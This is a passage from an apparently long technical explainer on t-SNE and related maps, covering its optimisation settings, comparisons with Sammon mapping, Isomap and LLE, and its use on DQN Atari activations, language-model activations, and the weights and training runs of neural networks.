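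A group that has to cross the map can be blocked by repulsion from the points in between. Early exaggeration makes crossing easier by multiplying all the data affinities by a constant for the first steps, which strengthens the attraction without changing the repulsion. With a factor of 4, the attraction on A in the table would be 1.497 instead of 0.374, while the repulsion would still be 0.360. Neighbours contract into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past each other. The clumps expand again when the exaggeration ends.

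SNE had no such phase. Hinton and Roweis instead added random jitter to the positions and slowly reduced it, which took several hours per map and required careful tuning.

Van der Maaten and Hinton used the same settings for all their maps. They ran 1,000 steps, with an exaggeration factor of 4 for the first 50. The momentum α was 0.5 until step 250 and 0.8 afterwards. The step size started at 100, and the program adjusted it, increasing it in directions where the gradient was stable. Li and Mossel give today's standard choices as 12 for the exaggeration and 200 for the step size. Current programs often start from an informative arrangement, such as a PCA projection, instead of a random one.

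These settings affect how fast the program reaches a low point of the objective function and which low point it reaches, but they don't change the function's value for a finished map. Perplexity does, because it changes the data affinities, and it therefore also changes which map is best.

### The digits and three older methods

For the MNIST map, van der Maaten and Hinton took a random sample of 6,000 digits, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. Even 6,000 digits make about 18 million pairs. They used PCA to reduce each picture from 784 numbers to 30, which sped up the distance calculations and removed some noise. Then they ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 40. They used the labels only to colour the finished map.

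They gave the same 30 numbers per digit to other methods, three of which appear in the main paper. Sammon mapping tries to reproduce the distances themselves and gives each pair a cost of

(distance in the data − distance on the map)² / distance in the data

up to a constant. If the map is off by 0.1, the cost is 0.1 for a pair that is 0.1 apart in the data, but only 0.001 for a pair that is 10 apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton object that tiny errors between nearly identical points count far too much.

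Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, here 12, and measures the distance between any two points along the shortest chain of links. It then looks for a map with similar distances. A single noisy point between two groups can link them and make them seem close. Locally linear embedding (LLE) describes each point as a weighted combination of its neighbours and looks for a map where the same weights still describe each point. Putting all the points in one spot would satisfy this perfectly, so LLE also requires them to have a certain spread. It can meet that requirement by scattering a few points widely and leaving the rest crowded together.

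The t-SNE map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. Within the group of 1s, each image's position reflected the slant of the stroke. Some digits were in the wrong group, but most of these were distorted and hard for people to identify. Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only the 0s, 1s and 7s were somewhat separate. On the Isomap and LLE maps, the digits overlapped heavily.

t-SNE's maps of other pictures also made sense. One dataset shows 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles as it turns through a full circle. t-SNE drew many of the objects as closed loops and placed the loops for four toy cars side by side, aligned by the direction the cars faced. Another dataset has 400 face photographs, ten per person. t-SNE measures similarity by comparing pixels, so it split some people's photographs into two groups, usually because the person faced another way, wore glasses or had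 a very different expression in some of them.

Most of this evidence consists of coloured maps that readers judge by eye, and t-SNE's developers made the comparison themselves, using one setting for each competing method. They also report a numerical test in which a classifier gives each digit the label of the nearest other digit. It mislabelled 5.75% of digits when it used the original 784 numbers, and 5.13% when it used only the two map coordinates. They made this map with a version of t-SNE that displays 6,000 digits but computes their affinities from random walks through all 60,000. The test favours the map, because t-SNE had used the test pictures, though not their labels, to lay it out. Even so, the low error shows that nearest neighbours on the map nearly always had the same label.

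Van der Maaten and Hinton also presented t-SNE as a way to reveal structure at many scales on a single map. A more recent comparison supports the claim about neighbours but not this broader one. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four datasets of texts, cells and human genomes. t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. But distances on the map matched distances in the data best with PCA and with multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances. On a dataset of mouse brain cells, t-SNE separated around a dozen families of cells but, unlike PCA, didn't show how these belong to three larger classes.

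### Weaknesses its developers listed

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE only for maps in two or three dimensions. They warn that the heavy tail may work badly in higher dimensions, where a larger share of the t-distribution lies far from its centre. For higher-dimensional maps, they suggest a t-distribution with a lighter tail.

Another weakness of t-SNE is that it relies on straight-line distances between near neighbours, which can mislead if the data vary in many independent ways. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* cites an estimate of about 100 such ways for pictures of faces. It suggests that t-SNE may work better on a representation learned by a neural network than on raw pixels, because several layers can describe complicated variation more simply. It adds that no method can fully show such data in two or three dimensions.

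"Visualizing Data using t-SNE" describes the non-convex cost function as a major weakness, because the program can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, and different random starts can give different maps. In the paper's experiments, the quality of the maps varied little from run to run. The paper argues that such a solution is often more useful than the best solution to a cost function that leaves out important aspects of a good map.

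Li and Mossel's results suggest that the map with the lowest cost may not be desirable. If all the points in a large dataset are equally far from each other, their data affinities are all equal. No more than three points on a flat map can be equally far apart unless the distance is zero, so the lowest-cost map puts all the points in the same spot. Li and Mossel also prove that, for a large number of random points on a sphere of very high dimension, the lowest-cost map squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny area. The proof uses one fixed bandwidth for all points instead of choosing one for each point, so it doesn't directly describe ordinary use. One explanation they consider for t-SNE's success is that its useful maps are good local solutions, not the lowest-cost ones.

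### Larger datasets and current practice

The 2008 version was impractical for data sets much larger than 10,000 points. Hinton and Roweis had already suggested borrowing shortcuts from simulations of gravity, and van der Maaten (2014) did this in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*. His Barnes–Hut version treats a distant clump of map points as a single point when it computes the repulsion. The time per step then grows like n log n instead of n², which made maps of millions of points possible. In 2019, Linderman and colleagues published another method, which computes the repulsion on a regular grid using the fast Fourier transform. According to de Bodt and colleagues, modern programs can easily handle tens of millions of points.

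The main alternative to t-SNE is UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points away, but its attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact. De Bodt and colleagues think the other differences between the two methods, such as how UMAP weights neighbours, matter little.

For both methods, De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving the optimisation settings at their defaults but trying several values for the number of neighbours (the perplexity, in t-SNE). They also advise looking at the same data with other methods, colouring the map by whatever else is known about the points, and reporting the software version and settings. An analyst who wants to cluster the points or train a classifier should usually use the higher-dimensional data, because the flat map distorts it. De Bodt and colleagues treat a pattern on a map as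 a hypothesis that the analyst still has to test by other means.

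## An Atari-playing network: what a map of a hidden layer shows

Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested that t-SNE might work better on a representation learned by a neural network than on raw pixels. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind tried this on their deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. The network takes the last four frames and estimates the total future reward after each joystick action, with later rewards counting for less. The program nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

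The researchers let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the last hidden layer's 512 activations for each game state, and ran t-SNE on them. They coloured each point from dark blue (low) to dark red (high) by the state's predicted value, which is the highest of its action numbers, and showed screenshots for some of the points.

Screens that looked alike mostly landed close together. Some screens with similar predicted values also landed close together, although they looked rather different. These screens differed in the orange bunkers that shelter the player, which matter little near the end of a level. The researchers considered this consistent with the network learning representations suited to playing well. A second map also included 30 minutes of human play. The human and computer states overlapped, which suggested that the representation also works for games the agent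 didn't play itself.

The similar values are weaker evidence than they seem, because DQN computes its action numbers from the last hidden layer with a single linear step. Suppose a layer has two activations and an action's number is 3a₁ + 4a₂. The weights have length 5, so the action's number can differ by at most 0.5 between two states that are 0.1 apart. States that are close together in this layer must therefore have similar values, whatever the network has learned. States with the same value can still be far apart, since (4, 0) and (0, 3) both give 12 but are 5 apart. The closeness of the different-looking screens is the informative part of the result, but the researchers illustrated it with selected screenshots and didn't count how often it happened.

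### From a map to a model of the agent

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made much fuller use of such maps. They trained DQN agents on three games and recorded 120,000 states for each game. Before running t-SNE, they used PCA to reduce each state's 512 activations to 50 numbers. They also wrote programs to extract facts from each frame, such as the ball's position or the oxygen left, and coloured the map by each fact in turn. Clicking on a point showed the game screen for that state.

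In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. Three clusters held states in which the agent was digging the tunnel. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, then moved to a group of clusters that differed in the ball's position. Another cluster came from a bug that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel.

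In the map for Seaquest, a submarine game, states with a rescued diver formed their own clusters, so the network distinguished them from other states. But it hadn't learned the value of collecting divers. Having a diver didn't raise the predicted value, and the agent never collected more than two of the six divers it needed for the large bonus. Saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies.

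To go beyond looking, Zahavy and colleagues built a simplified model of each agent's play. They gave every state three coordinates, its two t-SNE coordinates and its predicted value, and grouped the states into 15 to 25 clusters. Ordinary k-means clustering assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Their version assigns a point to the centre that is nearest to the whole run of states around it in time, so a single odd frame doesn't create a jump. They then counted how often the agent moved from each cluster to each other cluster and how much reward it collected on the way. A cluster's value in this model is

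value = reward on the way to the next cluster + γᵏ × value of the next cluster

averaged over the possible next clusters. Here k is the number of steps the move takes and γ is the discount per step, a number just below 1.

Zahavy and colleagues tested the model in several ways. Its values were close to DQN's estimates, and none of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better. The second test was easy to pass because successive frames of a game look alike, so almost any sensible grouping would produce fewer jumps between clusters than a random one. Comparing the model with clusters of raw screens would have been a harder test.

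The most practical test was an "eject button". The researchers built a model from 100 games and estimated separate transition probabilities for the best and worst of them. They followed 60 new games and ejected the agent once its moves looked more like those of the bad games. Games without an ejection scored on average 36% higher than all 60 games together in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. These figures show that the model can pick out games that will end with low scores, but not that the button improves play, because nobody took over after an ejection. A simpler alarm, such as a drop in DQN's predicted value, might pick out these games too, but the study doesn't compare the two.

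### The map of an untrained network

Structure on a map of a trained network may not come from training. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) checked this by also mapping networks with random weights. They scored each map by its neighbourhood hit, the fraction of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that share its class, averaged over 2,000 test images.

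The researchers expected the untrained network's map of handwritten MNIST digits to be much worse than a map of the raw pixels. In the pixel map, an average of 89.1% of a point's neighbours shared its class, compared with about 10% for neighbours chosen at random. The figure for the network's last hidden layer was 83.8% before training and 98.4% after. An analyst who saw only the map made after training might have attributed all of the grouping to what the network had learned, although most of it was already present in the images.

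Random weights preserve so much because they roughly preserve distances. If x and x′ are two images, a neuron's totals for them differ by

w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + w₂(x₂ − x′₂) + …

With independent random weights of mean 0 and variance s², the expected square of this sum is s²‖x − x′‖². Rauber and colleagues' layers have 1,000 neurons, so the random variation largely averages out and all the distances between images are multiplied by about the same number. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged. The ReLU functions and later layers distort the arrangement somewhat, which fits the small drop from 89.1% to 83.8%.

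The control produces a different result for harder images. The table includes house numbers from the SVHN dataset and photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

| Images | Network | Neighbourhood hit, untrained | Neighbourhood hit, trained | Accuracy of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | fully connected | 83.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
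| House numbers | fully connected | 20.9% | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| House numbers | convolutional | – | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | convolutional | – | 53.4% | 79.2% |

For house numbers, most of the grouping came from training. It also increased through the trained network, from 52.8% in the first hidden layer of the fully connected version to 67.0% in the last.

Judging such maps by eye can understate or overstate how well they separate classes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) maps cats and automobiles before and after training, and describes the untrained map as having no visible structure and the trained one as two separated clumps. But a point's nearest neighbour shared its class about 62% of the time on the untrained map, more than the 50% expected by chance if the classes are equally common, and only 78% of the time on the trained map.

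Neither Atari study includes this control. Successive game frames differ in only a few pixels, so even an untrained network would place them close together, and its map would probably have strings and clumps of similar screens. The colours on the map would also vary smoothly, because the untrained network's last step is linear too. An untrained network would be less likely to put very different screens side by side, which is another reason to give that observation the most weight.

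Comparison with an untrained network also matters for language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether related items cluster in the activations of two models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. With random weights, none of 20 tests was significant, so this clustering depended on training. However, two measures of how similarly the two models arrange their inputs gave higher scores in the middle layers before training than after it. The study attributes this to a few unusually large activations. Without the untrained models for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the trained models' similarity came from training.

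### A language model's map with a number beside it

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses t-SNE to map activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model with openly available weights. The model read 400 answers, about half of them true, to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose false answers are meant to sound plausible. Aiersilan mapped the 4,096 activations in layer 14 at each answer's last token and reports that true and false answers formed distinct clusters.

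He checked this with linear probes trained on the full activations. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.914, meaning it had a 91.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. He also divided the distance between the two classes' averages by the spread within the classes. This ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off around the layers where the probes did best.

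These figures support the claim that the layer separates the two kinds of answer, but the overlap seems greater than the word "distinct" suggests. The probe's accuracy was 82.5%, so it misjudged about one answer in six. If its scores for the two classes follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.914 means that the centres are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Two equal bell curves that close together add up to a single hump. A more flexible probe did no better. Calculating the neighbourhood hit would have shown how well the classes separate on the map itself.

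### Two classes in one blob

In every row of Rauber and colleagues' table except the first, the network is clearly more accurate than its map suggests. On CIFAR-10 it classified 79% of images correctly, though only 53% of neighbours on the map shared a class. Rauber and colleagues describe the evidence as lopsided, because clear groups on a map imply that the classification task is easy, but their absence doesn't imply that it is hard.

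An artificial example shows how much the two tools can differ. A layer has 1,000 activations, and pictures with and without stripes form two classes. Within each class, every activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The two class averages are 5 apart.

Suppose an analyst knows the direction from one class's average to the other's. The classes form two bell curves along that direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 5 apart. A boundary halfway between the centres is 2.5 standard deviations from each, so it sorts 99.4% of the pictures correctly.

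t-SNE starts from the distances between pictures instead. In one coordinate, the difference between two pictures of the same class has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The expected squared distance is therefore 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. For pictures of different classes, the gap between the averages adds 5² = 25, which makes 2,025. The squared difference in a single coordinate has a variance of 8, so the squared distance within a class has a standard deviation of √8,000, or about 89.

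The extra 25 is small compared with a spread of 89. If we pick one picture, then one more from each of the two classes, the one from the first picture's class is closer to it only about 59% of the time. The nearest neighbours are somewhat less mixed. With 500 pictures per class, about two thirds of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours would share its class.

The silhouette score makes the same point. For each picture, it compares a, the average distance to its own class, with b, the average distance to the other class:

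silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is about √2,000 ≈ 44.7 and b is √2,025 = 45, so the score is about 0.006. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, and 0 means hardly any separation.

A t-SNE map of these pictures may therefore show a single blob, perhaps with more striped pictures on one side. Without colours, it could look much like the map in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) of 500 random points from one bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 30, those points spread out evenly. The missing cluster doesn't show that the layer lacks the concept of stripes. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that a linear probe, because it is trained on labels, can divide data even where the points are spread with uniform density.

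Reducing the data with PCA first can change the map. The variance along the stripe direction is 1 + 2.5² = 7.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so PCA can find it if there are enough pictures. After reduction to 50 dimensions, squared distances would be roughly 100 within a class and 125 between classes, with a spread of about 20, and the classes would be much easier to see. In a real network, though, other properties may vary more than stripes do, and PCA would keep those first.

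The 99.4% also assumes that the analyst already has the right direction. With 50 striped pictures and 50 others, the difference of averages contains the true gap of length 5 plus random error. The error has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 in each coordinate, which adds up to 40 over 1,000 coordinates, so its typical length is √40 ≈ 6.3. The vector's cosine similarity to the true direction is then about

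5 / √(25 + 40) ≈ 0.62

This is an angle of about 52 degrees. If a colleague repeated the work with 100 new pictures, the new vector and the original would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.38. A vector would need roughly 740 pictures of each kind to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction.

This is hard to detect from accuracy. The 100 training pictures are certain to be linearly separable in 1,000 dimensions. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested small training sets from six datasets on real models, at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. Even on new pictures, the inaccurate stripe vector would be right about 94% of the time. That is good enough to detect stripes, but steering a network with this vector would add mostly noise.

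### Clusters that follow something else

Suppose some of the pictures in the example are also much darker than the rest, and this shifts their average by 40 in a direction unrelated to stripes. The squared distance between a dark picture and a light one is now about 1,600 larger than between two dark ones. The map will split into a dark clump and a light clump, each mixing striped and plain pictures. If most of the striped pictures happen to be dark, a viewer who colours the points only by stripes will see two clumps of mostly different colours and may conclude that the network separates stripes.

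Rauber and colleagues found a split of this kind in the house numbers. On the map of the convolutional network, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and the other of light digits on dark backgrounds. To test whether this difference explained the split, they converted the images to outlines, which removes the difference, and trained the networks again, and the double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.7 for the convolutional one, although outlines may also help in other ways, such as by removing differences in colour.

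When the inputs are text, their wording is easy to overlook. The blog post *Visualizing Representations* (2015) shows a t-SNE map of English sentences as represented by a network that translates them into French. The sentences in each of the main groups shared a first word, not necessarily a similar meaning, possibly because the activations were taken when the network was about to produce the first French word.

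*Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured a similar effect in language models, using two sets of emotional texts, one full of emotion words and the other written in clinical language without them. In the base version of one model, the silhouette score was 0.117 for grouping by set and 0.044 for grouping by emotion. In the version trained to follow instructions, emotion scored higher than set, at 0.091 compared with 0.066. In four of the six models tested, the activations grouped more by set than by emotion. All four scores are low, so neither grouping separated the activations cleanly.

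The clusters of true and false answers may reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject more than whether the answer is true, which a map coloured only by "true" and "false" would hide. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those that draw on a model's real associations with the subject and those that don't. On its t-SNE maps, false answers that drew on real associations were not separate from true answers, while the others were moderately separate. Detectors were also significantly better at catching false answers that didn't draw on real associations.

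This is a good reason to colour the same map in several ways, as de Bodt and colleagues advise and as Zahavy and colleagues did with oxygen and divers. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) does this for representations of data tables, using the maps only as a rough check on scores computed separately for each set of labels. Recolouring works only for properties that somebody has recorded, so the analyst still has to look at some of the inputs.

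## Trained networks as points: maps of weights and of training runs

Each point on the Atari maps was one game state, and the network stayed the same. A point can also represent a whole network, in which case a training run becomes a sequence of points.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues drew such strings in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) to study unsupervised pre-training, a popular training method at the time. Each layer first learns without labels, for example by restoring images with missing pixels. Ordinary training with labels then starts from the resulting weights instead of random ones. It was unclear why this reduced the average test error of networks with two hidden layers on MNIST from 1.77% to 1.37%.

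### Fifty runs with pre-training and fifty without

Erhan and colleagues trained 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without, each from its own random start. At successive moments in each run, they passed the 10,000 MNIST test images through the network and joined its ten outputs per image into one list of 100,000 numbers. They then ran t-SNE with its default settings on the lists from all 100 networks together.

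The pre-trained networks started in a different part of the map from the others, and the two groups stayed apart. Within each group, the runs moved together at first. After about seven passes through the training data, they split into long, thin paths that never came close again. Erhan and colleagues took this as a sign that each run was heading for a different local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves.

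They also made a map with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances across the whole dataset. On this map, the pre-trained networks filled a much smaller region than the networks without pre-training. The pre-trained networks also became more alike as training went on, while the others spread out. The t-SNE map could not have supported this comparison because t-SNE adjusts its bandwidth to the density around each point.

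The pre-trained networks separate on the t-SNE map but draw together on the Isomap map. t-SNE's emphasis on nearest neighbours could explain this apparent disagreement. Suppose that runs always stay 1 unit apart, and that each network moves 5 units between snapshots early in training but only 0.1 units later. An early snapshot's nearest neighbours are then the other networks at the same stage, while a late snapshot's nearest neighbours are earlier and later versions of the same network. t-SNE would draw the runs close together at first and then apart, even though the distance between them never changed. The jets are therefore weak evidence that the runs diverge. For the networks without pre-training, the Isomap map is better evidence of this.

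Neither map shows why pre-training helps, which Erhan and colleagues investigated with other experiments. In one, they drew new random weights with the same spread of values as the pre-trained ones. The error with two hidden layers was 1.69%, so the sizes of the weights explained little of the benefit. They also found that pre-trained networks did better on test images than other networks with the same training error. They concluded that pre-training mainly helps a network generalise rather than fit its training data.

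### Identical networks, different weights

Erhan and colleagues mapped outputs because the raw weights of two networks can't be compared directly. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

output = 5 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 1 × ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

Its weights, listed unit by unit with the output weights last, are (1, 2, 3, −1, 5, 1). Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, gives (3, −1, 1, 2, 1, 5). This reverses the order of the two terms in the formula, so the output is the same for every input. For the input (1, 1), both versions give 17.

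But the original's weight vector is √58, or about 7.6, from that of the copy, which computes the same function. It is closer to the all-zero weight vector, at a distance of √41, or about 6.4, even though a network with those weights always outputs 0.

A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings. Each of the two hidden layers in 3Blue1Brown's digit network has 16 units, which gives about 21 trillion orderings. The layers can be reordered independently, so together they have about 4 × 10²⁶. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for ResNet-50 at 10 to the power of 55,109. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes similar symmetries for the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of language models.

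*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) measured the effect of unit order on the trained weights of digit classifiers with 512 hidden units. One network started from random weights, and the others started from the same weights with some units swapped. After training, the distance between the weight vectors correlated strongly with the number of swaps. A t-SNE map of such networks would mostly show how their units happened to be ordered.

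One remedy is to reorder the units of one network until its weights are as close as possible to those of another. In the two-unit example, this would undo the swap and reduce the distance to zero. Finding the exact best ordering is too hard for a deep network, so Ainsworth and colleagues improve the ordering one layer at a time until it stops changing. The result may not be the best match. Reordering also leaves other symmetries in place. If the first unit's incoming weights doubled to (2, 4) and its output weight halved to 2.5, the network would still compute the same function, but no reordering could reverse the change.

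Mapping outputs avoids all these problems and works for networks with different designs. However, two networks that give the same answers on the test images may give different ones on other inputs, and their outputs don't show how each network computed its answers.

### Rows that share a coordinate system

Weights can be mapped directly if each coordinate means the same thing for every point. In the digit network's first hidden layer, each of a neuron's weights applies to a particular pixel, so neurons from different networks can share a map. This doesn't work for the second hidden layer, where a neuron's first weight applies to whichever neuron happens to come first in the layer below.

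The most familiar maps of this kind show embedding tables. A language model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, and the model looks up that row when the token appears in its input. Reordering the table's columns would rearrange every row in the same way and leave the distances between rows unchanged, so the ordering problem doesn't affect the map. A cluster of rows on a t-SNE or UMAP map, say of months or place names, is a group of tokens that the model represents similarly at its input. The row for "May" is the same whether the word means a month or a possibility. The model distinguishes the two meanings in later layers, so only a map of activations can show the difference.

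Researchers also often draw such maps for the directions that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild a layer's activations:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The directions d are parameters called decoder vectors. Each f measures how strongly its direction is active for a particular input. Each d has one coordinate for each activation in the layer, so all the decoder vectors fit on one map. Decoder vectors from two autoencoders trained on the same layer can also share a map, but those from autoencoders trained on two separate language models generally can't, because the models' activations have different coordinates.

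For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so nearest neighbours on such a map are usually vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The distance between embedding rows also depends on their lengths. The rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but are 5 apart, so an analyst who cares only about direction should first divide each row by its length.

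A map of decoder vectors doesn't show which directions are active together. Two directions at right angles may be active on all the same texts, and two nearly parallel ones may never be active at once. The analyst has to run the model on texts and count how often the directions are active together.

### Collections of trained networks

In weight-space learning, researchers treat whole networks as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists collections of networks, called model zoos, that range in size from about 3,900 two-layer networks to more than 1.7 million versions of small convolutional networks.

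Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained an autoencoder to compress each network's weights into a shorter list of numbers. During training, they showed it randomly reordered versions of each network so that it could learn to handle different orderings. Without this step, the autoencoder's performance on new networks broke down after a few rounds of training.

They then fitted linear probes to predict properties of networks that neither the autoencoder nor the probes had seen. The table shows results for a collection of digit classifiers with 4,970 parameters each. The "statistics" are simple summaries of each layer's weights, such as their mean and variance.

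| Property | Measure | Raw weights | Statistics | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | r² | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Training epoch | r² | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Learning rate | r² | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Share of training data used | r² | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Activation function | accuracy | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Method of setting initial weights | accuracy | 95% | 72% | 81% |

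Accuracy is easy to predict from the weights, but most training settings are much harder to predict. The statistics predict the first four properties better than the raw weights do, perhaps because they don't depend on the order of the units. The raw weights predict the last property best, probably because all the networks in this collection used the same random seed. Networks with the same initialisation method therefore started from similar weights, in the same order.

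The paper's UMAP maps fit this explanation. In collections with fixed seeds, networks with the same initialisation method and activation function formed clusters, which dispersed when the seeds were random. An analyst who saw only the fixed-seed maps might have attributed the clusters to what the networks had learned.

The predictions don't rest on the maps. Schürholt and colleagues also tried UMAP coordinates as input to the probes, and on a collection of tiny networks these explained almost none of the variance in accuracy, compared with 90% for the compressed weights. (A linear probe might miss information that UMAP arranges in a curve.)

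Predictors built on one collection of networks often work poorly on another. Schürholt and colleagues predicted how networks would rank by the gap between their training and test accuracy, and compared the predicted order with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A predictor built on the digit classifiers scored 0.36 on other digit classifiers, 0.23 on networks that classify house numbers and 0.02 on networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

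More recent work tries to recover what a network was trained on. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 convolutional networks trained on 20 image datasets. They trained an autoencoder to give each network a representation close to that of its own dataset and far from those of the other datasets. On a t-SNE map, the networks formed tight clusters by dataset, whereas without this extra training the clusters overlapped substantially.

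The clusters are unsurprising because the autoencoder had learned to produce them, so Asefaw and colleagues added a numerical test. They guessed each network's dataset from its nearest neighbours in the full representation, and were right 98% of the time with the extra training and 77% without it. The second figure is far above chance, so the full representation contained a lot of information about the datasets that the overlapping map didn't show. Both figures may be too high, though, because each training run contributed five snapshots from successive epochs. A snapshot's nearest neighbours could include others from its own run, which would make its dataset easy to guess.

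A stricter test used networks that the autoencoder had not seen. For sample images from a given dataset, the nearest network came from that dataset 95% of the time, compared with 10% without the extra training. For new datasets, the nearest network was 26.3% accurate before any further training, hardly better than an older method's 25.8%.

All these networks are small by current standards. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises most evaluations in the field for using networks very different from those people deploy, and introduces collections of networks with up to 86 million parameters each. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends the predictions to networks still in training and estimates their final accuracy from their current weights.

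### Speed and distance along a path

A t-SNE map of a training run doesn't show how fast the network changes. Suppose a run has 100 early snapshots spaced 1 unit apart and 100 late ones spaced 0.01 apart, all along a line. t-SNE uses a bandwidth about 100 times smaller for the late snapshots than for the early ones. Away from the ends of the two stretches, neighbouring snapshots therefore have the same affinities, and t-SNE draws both stretches with similar spacing. The network seems to move at a steady speed, although it has slowed down by a factor of 100. The length of the path on the map is also unreliable, because saving snapshots more often makes a stretch take up more of the map.

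t-SNE can also break a path into pieces. Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, showed this with an artificial dataset shaped like a connected tree, which both t-SNE and UMAP split into fragments. For their own maps they used PHATE, which imagines a random walker stepping between neighbouring points and treats two points as close if walkers from both would probably end up in the same places. Their points were whole weight vectors. They took one trained network, moved its weights a short way in random directions and retrained it from each new position. Since all the runs began near the same network, its units presumably kept their places, which makes the raw weights easier to compare.

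M-PHATE is a version of PHATE designed for following a network through training. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) describe each hidden unit at each epoch by its activations on a fixed set of inputs. They use activations instead of weights partly because units in different layers have different numbers of weights. M-PHATE links each unit to similar units in the same epoch and to itself in other epochs.

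In a test on a digit classifier, M-PHATE's developers compared how fast the units moved on the map with how fast the network's error on new images changed. The correlation was 0.81 for M-PHATE and −0.04 for ordinary t-SNE. However, t-SNE was slightly better at keeping a unit's ten nearest epochs together, preserving 96% of them compared with 95% for M-PHATE. t-SNE therefore kept the local order of the path but not its speed. The test used one small network, and the developers were evaluating their own method.

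Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, went back to mapping outputs, on a much larger scale. They collected 151,407 snapshots from networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,296 combinations of design, training method and random start. The distance between two networks u and v is

d = −average over images of ln Σ √(p_u × p_v)

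where the sum runs over the classes and the p's are the probabilities that the two networks give each class. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the distance is about 0.51. Identical predictions give 0.

Mao and colleagues matched runs by progress instead of time so that differences in training speed would not distort the comparison. They measured a network's progress by finding the nearest point on the shortest path from equal probabilities for every class to perfect answers. Networks of the same design followed very similar paths from different random starts, and the paths of different designs could be told apart. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path. These similar paths are compatible with the separate jets on Erhan and colleagues' map if the gaps between runs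 are small compared with the length of the path.

Mao and colleagues computed these results from the full table of distances and used the map only as an illustration. They chose a relative of PCA over t-SNE and UMAP, which they say distort the global arrangement. Its first three coordinates captured 76% of the structure in the distances. But one of the three counts negatively:

squared distance = (difference in 1st)² − (difference in 2nd)² + (difference in 3rd)² + …

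Two networks that differ by 3 in each of the first two coordinates and agree in the rest would look far apart on the page, although the distance between them is zero.

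## Different data, same map: what cannot be read from a t-SNE plot

A t-SNE map can't show how fast a training run moves, because t-SNE adjusts its bandwidth to the density around each point. The same adjustment distorts maps of other data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson applied t-SNE to two round clusters of artificial data in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. The clusters appeared about the same size on the map.

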